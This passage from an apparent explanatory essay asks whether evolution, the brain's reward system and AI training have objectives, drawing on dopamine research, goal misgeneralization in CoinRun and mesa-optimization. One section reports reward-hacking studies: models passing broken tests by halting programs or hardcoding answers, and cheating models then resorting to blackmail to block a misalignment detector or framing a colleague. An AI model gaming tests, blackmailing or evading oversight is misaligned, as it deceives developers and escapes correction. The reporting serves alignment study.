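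The book's own example, sucralose, is also ambiguous. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that too much sugar is bad for health and fertility when food is plentiful. Sucralose may therefore bring people closer to what evolution "wanted", and nobody is starving because they can't stop eating it. As with diet soda, whether sucralose counts as a failure depends on which effect of a sweet tooth we judge it by.

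A more recent criticism is that selection and AI training work on different things. Selection favors some genomes over others, and a genome only influences how a brain will develop. Perhaps no genome could guarantee that an adult will want one very abstract thing, whatever their experiences growing up. Training adjusts the AI system itself, so developers don't face the same obstacle. For a similar reason, Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that learning within a person's lifetime is a closer parallel to AI training.

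Together, these criticisms seriously weaken the inference from "humans don't pursue fitness" to "AI systems probably won't pursue what we train them for". They don't affect the weaker claim that such a mismatch is possible, and some of the harshest critics accept that the human case shows it is.

### Disobeying evolution and differing from it

People on both sides often confuse two claims that depend on different premises. One is that humans have gone against what evolution intended for them. The other is that a process can select minds by one criterion and produce minds that want something else.

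| Premise | Humans went against an intention | A criterion doesn't fix motives |
|---|---|---|
| Something intended humans to spread their genes | Needed | Not needed |
| There is one exact measure of success | Needed, to say what the intention was | Not needed |
| Humans do badly by that measure | Needed | Not needed |
| People want things for reasons other than the effects that led selection to favor those wants | Needed | Needed |

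The first claim fails because natural selection doesn't intend anything. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, and TekhneMakre came to a similar view during the dialogue with Cannell. TekhneMakre ends by distinguishing two kinds of misalignment. A mind is *values-misaligned* if another agent made it and it acts against that agent's goals. It is *selection-misaligned* if a process selected strongly for one thing and produced a mind that tries to achieve another. Humans can't be values-misaligned with evolution because evolution isn't an agent, but they can be selection-misaligned with it.

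The second claim doesn't depend on the first. Selection presumably favored parental love because it helped children who carried their parents' genes. People who adopt an unrelated child can love that child just as much, and reminding them that they aren't related won't change this. We can recognize this without assuming that evolution had a goal they failed to meet, or deciding whether it selects for gene copies, traits or existence. The second claim is also compatible with Cannell's view that humanity is a great success, because people can have many descendants without wanting to spread their genes.

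It is also compatible with much of the objection about particular traits. If we say that selection favored "caring about children", then humans want just what selection favored, but that is because we have used the motive itself to describe what selection favored. We can still ask why caring about children spread, and the answer involves effects that parents needn't want or even know about.

Unlike evolution, AI training involves people who intend the system to do something, so both kinds of misalignment are possible. But the human case doesn't tell us how likely they are. Our ancestors couldn't desire inclusive fitness because they lacked the concept, but an AI system might understand what its trainers want. Even then, it might acquire a different motive if that motive led to the same behavior throughout its training.

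## Does the brain's reward system have a target?

Unlike natural selection, the brain's reward system is a product of selection, so it can have a selected-effect function, as a heart does. It is also an optimizing process, since it strengthens some behaviors and weakens others during an animal's life. The case for an intended objective is therefore stronger for the reward system than for evolution, but it isn't obvious whether that objective would be dopamine, fruit juice, a well-fed body or surviving offspring.

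### What dopamine neurons respond to

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and got a drop of fruit juice for doing so. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual exactly when the juice would have come.

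Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons signal a reward prediction error, which they wrote as

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t + 1) − V̂(t).

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V̂(t) is the animal's estimate of the total reward still to come, and γ is the discount factor. The formula comes from *temporal difference learning*, a method engineers also use to train machines. It explains why a rat that already expects food after a light learns nothing about a sound later played with the light. The food arrives as expected, so there is no error to learn from.

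Suppose the juice is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, so each error changes the estimate by a tenth of the error. We can ignore discounting. The monkey doesn't know when the light will come on, so it expects nothing until then, and the error when the light comes on equals the monkey's current estimate of what the light is worth.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
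| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

The error at the juice shrinks by a tenth on every trial and approaches zero. The total error stays the same, so learning moves the burst to the light without making it bigger. If a bell always rang before the light, the burst would move to the bell. A monkey that could predict everything would have no bursts, while one that never learned would have a burst with every drop of juice. So a rule that maximized dopamine firing would not improve the monkey's predictions.

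The same is true if the errors also guide the monkey's choices. Suppose one lever always gives one drop of juice, and another gives two drops half the time and otherwise nothing. The second lever keeps producing errors of about +1 and −1, but these cancel out, so the monkey ends up valuing both levers at about one drop. The rule favors actions that bring more reward, regardless of how many surprises they bring.

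### Where the theory stands now

Dudhabhate and Costa think the resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. There is also evidence that the signal causes learning. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the rats already expected their reward. The rats then learned about an added cue they would otherwise have ignored.

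Other findings don't fit the original theory. Dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the brain behave differently. In one region, dopamine release rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. Some dopamine neurons respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two have about the same value. Dopamine also contributes to some learning that involves no reward. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original theory "probably too simple". They think a broader notion of prediction error can explain several of the exceptions, but not all.

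A more basic challenge concerns the learning rate, which was fixed in the juice example. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water was coming. One group had 50 trials a day, 60 seconds apart, and the other had six, 600 seconds apart. The first group needed about 94 trials to learn and the second about nine, so both took roughly the same total time. A dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group. Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it.

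The two sides also disagree about what happens when an animal starts getting extra rewards at other times. Qian, Burrell and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue more if they come without warning than if another cue precedes them. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), says their results reaffirm the prediction-error theory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes this, because an animal might treat the two cues as one, in which case every reward would still follow that one cue.

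Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the theory significantly or to abandon it. Neither outcome would mean that learning maximizes dopamine firing. But if dopamine also signals errors about things other than reward, calling it *the* reward signal is misleading, and even the criterion of reward learning becomes uncertain.

### How learning can give a behavior a function

A rat's lever pressing can't have gotten a function directly from natural selection, because the rat's ancestors had no levers. Philosophers have suggested several ways that learning could give it one.

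A behavior produced by the reward system might have a derived function, like the one Millikan would give to the caddis fly's stones. If the reward system has the function of producing behaviors that get food, then pressing a lever can have the derived function of getting food.

Dretske thinks learning can give an animal's inner states functions that don't come from evolution. A bird eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and from then on avoids anything that looks like a monarch. Seeing those wings produces an inner state that now makes the bird stay away, and the state acquired this role because it indicated monarchs. Dretske concludes that indicating monarchs has become its function. If the bird avoids a harmless butterfly that looks the same, it has made a mistake by a standard that comes from its own past.

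On Garson's generalized selected-effect theory, a connection between brain cells gets a function if it outlasts its rivals because of something it does. Garson and Papineau use this idea in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* to address a common objection to teleosemantics, that people can think about things that didn't exist when their brains evolved. If learning also creates functions, a state can represent something that didn't matter to our distant ancestors.

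The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of a rat that sees food in a maze, works out an efficient route, and follows it. If the rat has got food this way before, that success strengthened the whole system of computation and behavior. On Shea's account, an outcome can become a system's function if learning from that outcome helped make the system likely to produce it again.

These accounts mostly agree about a rat that presses a lever for food, but they differ if the lever instead sends a current through an electrode in the rat's brain. On Millikan's account, the pressing gets its function from a system that evolved to do something other than get this stimulation, so it probably isn't doing what learned behavior is for. On Garson's account, the connections behind the pressing lasted longer than competing ones because they led to stimulation, so they are doing what they are for. Shea's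 account seems to give the same result as Garson's. Learning can therefore create a standard that the behavior meets, even if the behavior fails by the standards of the system that learned it.

### Four possible targets

The reward system might have any of four targets: the dopamine signal, the events that normally trigger it (such as a sweet taste), a balanced state of the body, or fitness. These usually occur together, but not always.

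| Target | A rat stimulates its brain instead of eating | A hungry rat drinks sweet water with no calories | A full rat turns down sugar | A rat mates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Success | Success, at least at first | Loses little | Success |
| Triggering events | Failure | Success | Failure | Success |
| Bodily balance | Failure | Failure | Success | No clear benefit |
| Fitness | Failure | Failure | Usually a success | Success |

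*Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* traces the early evidence on electrical self-stimulation to James Olds and Peter Milner's experiments with rats. As Schultz and colleagues mention, rats press bars to excite pathways associated with dopamine neurons, and often prefer this to food and sex. The experiments show that the dopamine signal, or something close to it, can strengthen a behavior without any of the signal's usual causes. This is evidence about the criterion by which the system strengthens behavior, not about what the system is for, even if it seems to favor the signal as the target. When Dennett's vending machine accepts a Panamanian coin in the United States, we don't conclude that its job was to collect Panamanian coins. A rat can also keep pressing the bar without having any inner state that represents dopamine.

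Addictive drugs raise the same issue. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on other neurons. In 2004, David Redish proposed that such drugs cause a prediction error that better predictions can't cancel. If the learning rate is 0.1 and every dose adds an error of at least 0.5, the drug's estimated value rises by at least 0.05 each time. After 100 doses it has risen by at least 5, and it never levels off, whereas a drop of juice can't be worth more than 1. On this theory, addiction is a clear case of a learning system going wrong, but we can call it wrong only if the system's target is something other than the dopamine signal.

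However, Redish's theory also implies that a drug should always teach an animal about a new cue, because the drug is always better than expected. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. If a tone had already accompanied the cocaine, the rats learned little about a light added later, just as they would have with food. So prediction errors that never shrink can't be the whole explanation of addiction.

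Outcome devaluation is a better test of what an animal is aiming at. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, the rats ate the pellets and received injections that made them ill. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets, and these rats pressed it less than rats whose illness had not been paired with the pellets. Pressing the lever had never earned them a bad pellet, so learning hadn't directly weakened the pressing. The simplest explanation is that they had pressed it *for* the pellets and no longer wanted them. Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing at about the same rate even after the pellets had been paired with illness. Their pressing had become a habit that no longer depended on whether they wanted the pellets.

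Two rats can therefore press the same lever through the same kind of learning, although only one of them has the pellet as its goal. We don't need to suppose that either rat has a dopamine signal as its goal.

Devaluation is also evidence against a fixed list of rewarding events. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, devaluing a particular reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes evidence that, in the minute after eating, signals from the gut trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, which connects a food's flavor with its nutrients. If learning depends on nutrients as well as taste, the system can partly correct for foods that merely taste nutritious.

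In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed that an event is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. A drink is rewarding to an animal that is short of water, but not to one that already has enough. This explains devaluation by satiety well, but bodily balance can't be the only target, because sex doesn't correct a shortage of anything the body needs to stay alive. Fitness covers both sex and water, and it is the criterion by which natural selection shaped the reward system. But nothing in a rat's brain measures how many grandchildren the rat will have, so fitness can't be what strengthens its behavior.

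Papineau's idea of a specific function suggests that the reward system is for something narrower than fitness, namely strengthening behaviors that bring the animal things it needs, such as food, water and mates. On this view, self-stimulation is a failure, but this doesn't imply that the system or the rat is trying to have descendants. As with a sweet tooth, it remains open whether to describe the need as one for sugar or for calories.

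### Where rewards come from

In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas discusses what Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the "paradox of reward". A programmer can decide that shooting a monster in a video game is worth ten points, but nobody awards an animal points for eating an apple. The apple only provides a taste, which the animal's brain has to treat as rewarding.

One explanation is that evolved mechanisms turn certain sensations into rewards. Juechems and Summerfield add that people set targets for themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that progress towards these targets becomes rewarding. Natural selection may explain why people can set such targets, but it did not select for specific ones like going to graduate school.

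A brain that sets its own rewards could in principle make everything rewarding and do nothing. Samuel Gershman, the author of *Subjective functions*, points out that animals that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't live long. He also proposes a more direct safeguard, which is to choose goals by *expected prediction error*. If we add up the discounted errors over an endless future, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for the robot in the corridor, and what remains is

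V(s) − V̂(s).

The reward prediction error is the reward the agent will actually get, starting from state s, minus the reward it currently expects. If everything were equally wonderful and the agent knew it, the difference would be zero, so the agent would gain nothing by convincing itself that everything is wonderful. It would also lose interest in a maze once it had mastered it, and look for something it couldn't yet do.

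While the agent's estimate stays fixed, V̂(s) is a constant, so maximizing the difference leads to the same actions as maximizing reward. Watching an agent work towards a single goal therefore can't tell us which of the two it is pursuing. Its behavior afterwards is more informative. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that gave food every time, but only if a colored light told them in advance whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that they expected too little from the first option and were drawn to the resulting positive errors. If so, the signal may sometimes be part of what animals pursue, though he had to assume that the pigeons were pessimistic to get this result.

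Gershman also notes that we can treat hunger as part of the agent or as part of its environment. If it is part of the agent, the agent's reward function changes as it eats. If it is part of the environment, the reward function stays fixed and gives food a high value when the agent is hungry and a low value when it is full. Both descriptions predict the same behavior, so there may be no further fact about whether the target has moved.

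### Does learning from reward make reward the goal?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an influential essay in AI alignment, relies heavily on human examples. It defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that learning from reward doesn't usually produce such an agent.

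Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "my friends are fun" and "the pizza place is nearby." You become more likely to go out for pizza again, but few of those thoughts were about reward, so you don't become much more interested in reward itself. If you had gone because you wanted to activate your reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought.

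Turner makes the same argument about a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot may work out what the button does, but its training has strengthened habits of dealing with trash, not of seeking the button. If it cares about clean floors, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about buttons. Turner suggests that this is why people don't usually want to stimulate their own reward systems. They care about their dogs, for example, and can see that the stimulation would make them stop caring.

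Turner gives two replies to the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward, so it should eventually produce reward optimizers. First, evolution selected for inclusive fitness and didn't produce creatures that maximize it. Second, if the robot gets a reward only when it puts trash away, selection for getting rewards is equally selection for putting trash away. Mathematical proofs that a learner will find the most rewarding behavior don't support the objection much, because they typically assume that the learner tries everything. Such a learner would eventually cross the world to take a drug if the drug was rewarding enough, but people never try most of the things they could do.

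The self-stimulation experiments fit this argument fairly well, since rats keep pressing the bar *after* they have felt what it does. But they also show how completely a direct route to the signal can displace an animal's other motives once the animal has found it. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button away from an AI system until it can understand the consequences of pressing it, just as we keep cocaine away from babies.

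Some critics reply that the argument applies only to simple kinds of learning. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting it to "model-free" methods, which strengthen actions that worked but don't learn to predict what an action will lead to. People also plan, and the devaluation experiments suggest that rats do too. If an agent chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, it seems natural to call reward its target. This is a good reason not to extend Turner's conclusion to every learner. However, a rat that plans to get a pellet because it expects the pellet to be good isn't planning to get dopamine. Whether a planner seeks the reward signal itself depends on what it has learned to predict and value.

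Turner also acknowledges that people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This suggests that we care about more than the events that usually trigger rewards. It doesn't quite show that we care about the reward signal, since pleasure and prediction errors are probably different.

Other critics think Turner is attacking a position few people hold, because researchers who say that an AI system "wants reward" are often using shorthand. That may be true of many, but the shorthand still conflates the criterion that shapes a system with the goal the system acquires.

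### Is lifetime learning a better model of AI training?

Turner's essay grew partly out of conversations with Quintin Pope, who compares AI training with lifetime learning rather than with evolution. The table shows the comparison.

| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What sets up the learning | Natural selection shapes the brain's reward circuitry | Researchers choose a reward function and a type of network |
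| What does the learning | Experience changes the brain | Training changes the network |
| What comes out | A person's values | The system's goals, if it has any |

If this is right, we can learn little about AI training from the gap between what people want and what would spread their genes. The more relevant gap is between what people want and what their reward systems reinforce. Pope's supporters find this encouraging, because people often come to love the things that rewarded them as they grew up. But many people also refuse drugs that they know would be extremely rewarding, so a learner can end up opposed to the behavior that would earn the most reward. That is good news if we are worried about AI systems seizing control of their own rewards, but a problem if we want them to pursue exactly what we reward.

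There are also differences between a childhood and a training run. AI developers can choose what a system experiences and how much reward each action gets. Parents can praise a child for telling the truth, but they can't decide how her brain will respond. Language models have usually learned about rewards from text before anyone starts rewarding them. Turner once argued that a learner would acquire other values before it had any concept of reward, but has since dropped that argument for these systems. The learning rules may differ as well. If Burke and colleagues are right, a mouse can learn just as fast with a tenth of the trials, provided they are spread over the same period, unlike the usual trial-by-trial algorithms.

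Even a good analogy with learning would not cover everything that brains do. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko criticizes researchers who train a network to do something people can do and then treat it as a model of how the brain does it. A scientist who had never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and build a radiator to explain how. The radiator would also heat up when plugged in, but it would not show that the bulb's heat is a side effect of producing light.

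Elber-Dorozko thinks chess is a similar case. A chess program can be trained solely to win at chess, but human brains didn't evolve to play it, so we shouldn't expect them to work like the program. A grandmaster is a partial exception, because years of practice have strengthened the habits that win games, and on Garson's theory winning may now be the function of some of those habits. But the practice changed a brain that already had other uses. So we can't assume that each thing a person does well has its own objective somewhere in the brain, or that a process optimizing for that objective put it there.

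## Whose objective does a trained AI system have?

People design the training of an AI system, whereas nobody designed natural selection or the brain's reward system. They choose a task, write a rule that scores performance, and run an algorithm that adjusts the system's parameters to improve the score. But they don't design the resulting mechanisms, and often can't explain how these work. "The system's objective" can therefore mean what the designers want, what the score rewards, what training actually strengthened, or what the finished system pursues. These can be hard to tell apart until the system meets a situation that didn't come up in training.

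### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It could still get past the obstacles, so it had kept its skill but was using it to go to the wrong place.

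The table compares this agent with a language model that learns to write programs and finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

| | CoinRun agent | Language model that cheats on tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | Collecting the coin | Programs that work |
| What the reward specifies | Reaching the coin | Passing the tests |
| What training strengthened | Going right, past the obstacles | Tricks that pass the tests |
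| What the system pursues | Getting as far right as possible | Hard to tell from the tricks alone |

The reward in CoinRun matched what the researchers wanted, but the agent still didn't do what they intended. In the programming case, the reward itself allowed cheating.

How often an agent gets the coin is poor evidence of whether it is pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a newly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that runs to the right will often bump into the coin on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

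Langosco and colleagues also examined what their agent was pursuing. It had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was coming. The training algorithm used the critic's estimates to correct the actor. These estimates were high near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek the places the critic rated highly, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, so the actor had learned to seek neither the reward nor what the critic had substituted for it.

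The researchers got an agent to go for the coin by changing the levels, without changing the reward. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. So what training selects for depends on both the reward function and the situations in which a system earns its rewards.

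In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the line was in its way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether it succeeded depends on whether the designers wanted it to find yellow things or lines. The agent's past rewards don't show which, because every object that earned one was both yellow and a line. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", but here we need to know what somebody actually intended.

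### Where the "outer objective" came from

By 2016, AI safety researchers were discussing whether a product of optimization might pursue its own ends, often using evolution as their example. They called such a product an "optimization daemon". Hubinger and colleagues found this name misleading, partly because it made the product sound like a person. In 2019 they introduced the terms "base objective" for the objective used in training and "mesa-objective" for the objective of an optimizer that training produces. They also distinguished a system's "purpose", which is what training optimized it to do, from its "goal", which is what the system itself optimizes for. An image classifier, for example, has a purpose but usually no goal.

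A system's *behavioral objective* is the objective its behavior appears to optimize. Even a bottle cap has one, namely behaving like a bottle cap, so a system doesn't need to be sophisticated to have a behavioral objective. The CoinRun experiments are about behavioral objectives. Langosco and colleagues point out that their work doesn't show the agent contains an optimizer, and that an agent could run past coins without one.

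The meaning of "outer alignment" has also shifted. In 2019 it meant matching the criterion to the programmers' wishes. Evan Hubinger later redefined it as the problem of finding a reward or loss function such that a system *that optimized for it* would be desirable, which also treats the criterion as a possible goal for the system.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano noticed that researchers equivocate when they use a reward function to rank systems or their behavior and then hope that the system will adopt the same ranking as its own goal. Alex Turner quotes this remark in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, which argues that researchers shouldn't try to make that ranking the system's goal at all.

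Suppose we want an AI system to make diamonds, and we score each of its plans by how many diamonds a very clever person expects the plan to produce. A system that fully adopted this score as its goal would aim to raise the person's estimate rather than to make diamonds. It would prefer a plan that fooled the person into expecting many diamonds, even if the plan produced none. To prevent this, we would need a judge that a very intelligent system couldn't fool. Turner thinks nobody knows how to write a score that meets this standard for any real-world task, even for making a copy of a strawberry and then doing nothing else.

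Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like one. Similarly, animal trainers reward small steps towards a trick, although the steps aren't what they ultimately want. If Turner is right, a system that doesn't adopt its outer objective hasn't necessarily gone wrong, and "objective" may be a misleading name for a tool. The outer objective still matters because AI developers need to predict how it will shape the system, which they can't do just by asking what would score highest.

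### The same reward under different instructions

If a reward is like a chisel, the same reward should be able to produce different systems. Recent experiments on *reward hacking* (earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured) suggest that it can.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct program would fail, but the model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers. They included hints about these tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating nearly every time.

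They then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules to get a larger role at the firm. Models that had learned to cheat behaved considerably worse overall than models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes.

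The result was different when the researchers told the models during training that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated. Researchers call adding such an instruction *inoculation prompting*. One explanation is that the same reward strengthened different dispositions. Cheating with the instruction was a way of doing what the developers had asked, whereas cheating without it meant exploiting their mistake, so the reward may have strengthened a more general willingness to act against people's wishes.

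Getting the model to approve of reward hacking beforehand didn't have the same effect. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards it spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and rated its own cheating more favorably. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five.

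The documents could influence later training in other ways. Another set described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences, and models that read it and then learned to cheat gave that kind of moral reason more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than breaking an old one, such as the one between cheating and other bad behavior. If so, a system's stated values may be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

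A less interesting explanation of inoculation prompting is that the model learns to cheat only when it sees the special instruction. The results in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fit this explanation, since two models cheated almost 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But the explanation is incomplete, because the content of the instruction also matters. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained the language model Qwen 2 7B on ready-made examples of cheating. Instructions that asked for cheating reduced later cheating much more than four unrelated instructions did.

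The size of the effect is uncertain. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), other researchers have found that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that any fixed instruction would produce part of its effect. Jose and Stastny studied one model in one environment, and they mention a similar experiment by Satvik Golechha and colleagues that showed no measurable benefit. Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation prompting to train some of its Claude models.

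Even a partial effect means we can't work out what a system will pursue from its reward function alone. We can't always work it out from its behavior in training either. The essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that a system's reflection may also change its motivations, which an account based only on what training selected would miss.

### Does training produce goals or only functions?

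These experiments are about what goals a system pursues, but some philosophers doubt that every trained system has goals. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned.

In supervised learning, a system receives an input, produces an output, and then gets the correct answer. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. If it mistakes a panda for a cat, that doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. It can therefore learn to do something unrewarding now to get a reward later.

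Suppose a program has to pick up a key, which earns nothing, and then open a chest, which earns a reward of 1. It initially estimates the value of both actions as 0. After each action, it moves its estimate for that action halfway towards the sum of the reward it just received and the estimated value of the next action.

| Attempt | Estimated value of picking up the key | Estimated value of opening the chest |
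|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The program learns to assign value to the key because of what the key leads to. Butlin calls this kind of learning sensitive to *instrumental value*. In Butlin's view, a system has goals if and only if it learned to respond selectively to its inputs through this kind of learning, which uses information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs to earn more reward over a whole task. AlexNet's parts have functions, because training preserved them for their effects, but AlexNet has no goals.

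This account depends on a system's history, as the selected-effect theory does. If engineers use supervised learning to copy a game-playing agent, the copy makes the same moves as the original, but Butlin thinks it has no goals. The original keeps its goals even if the engineers stop it from learning further. The distinction does not help someone who only wants to predict the next move.

In 2022, Butlin concluded that language models that had only learned to predict text were not agents. In that kind of training, a model's guess about one word doesn't affect what it sees next. But as Jose and Stastny mention, developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on programming and other tasks. A model that is fixing a bug might run a command, read the result and edit a file, and get a reward only if the final tests pass. Its early actions change what it sees later, and training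 strengthens them because of a reward that comes at the end. This seems to meet Butlin's conditions for agency, so on this view the model has goals.

A model that answers single questions and gets a reward when people like the answer is harder to classify. If we count the whole answer as one action, the model can't affect its next input, and Butlin holds that learning which action gets the most reward is not enough for agency. If we count each word as an action, every word changes the input for the next one, and the same training seems to produce an agent. Butlin's conditions don't settle which way we should count.

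Having goals may also be a matter of degree. Butlin thinks a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does. A language model begins with habits picked up from text, which people wrote for their own purposes. In this respect it resembles the copy of the game-playing agent. Reinforcement learning may then reshape some of those habits and leave others mostly unchanged.

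Butlin's account also seems to imply that a system's goal is to get more reward. By that standard, the CoinRun agent fails when it runs past the coin, while a language model that cheats on its tests succeeds. Langosco and colleagues found a failure like the CoinRun agent's in a game with keys and chests. They trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

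These cases show that a system can have a goal in Butlin's sense and reliably pursue something else. They don't refute the account, because Butlin isn't trying to describe what an agent has in mind or to separate deliberate actions from habits.

### What are the parts of a network for?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply the idea of selected effects to a network's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. Training tends to keep combinations of weights that reduce the network's errors, as natural selection tends to keep traits that raise fitness. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. They think this difference doesn't matter, because in both cases an optimizing process creates a clear sense of a goal.

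Going downhill doesn't show that something has a goal, since the marble also goes downhill and has none. The better argument is that the network has its present weights because of what earlier weights did. But Garson's theory may still not apply, because it requires a population and training usually adjusts a single network. Shea's account fits better because it requires only learning from outcomes.

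An experiment with the board game Othello shows what such a function might be. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without describing the board or the rules. A separate program could identify from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited this activity to change the state of a square, the model predicted different moves.

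Training rewarded the model only for predicting moves, yet it kept track of the board. Both descriptions are compatible because the model predicts moves by tracking the board. The history of selection supports both, as it does for a sweet tooth.

### Are language models just next-token predictors?

Many people describe language models as "just" predicting the next token. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this description to predict the models' mistakes. They compare this to explaining a bird's abilities by its way of life. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds in the ground and find them months later, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. If predicting Internet text shaped language models in a similar way, the models should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks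 where likelihood is irrelevant.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher by shifting each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when the answer was unlikely. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it did poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

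These results are good evidence that training leaves traces in a system's later behavior, though they don't show what current models can do. They also don't show that predicting tokens is what a language model is *for*. McCoy and colleagues mention that people get back pain partly because our distant ancestors walked on four legs. That history still affects the human spine, even though the spine is no longer for walking on four legs.

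McCoy and colleagues left out the later training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that this training can change a model's function. Play-Doh, for example, was originally a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colors and molds to suit that use. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant. But the company doesn't seem to have altered the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues think it is still just a water displacer. They liken language models to Play-Doh because developers further train them to answer questions and give advice.

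Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that "it predicts the next token" leaves too much unexplained. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only one can tell you how to whisk an egg. They compare this kind of explanation to explaining evolution by genes alone, without considering how genes work together in an organism. The comparison is a good reason to study larger patterns in a model. But it doesn't establish that giving baking advice is the second model's function, since the two models might differ only in the text they learned from.

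### Giving functions to parts that nobody understands

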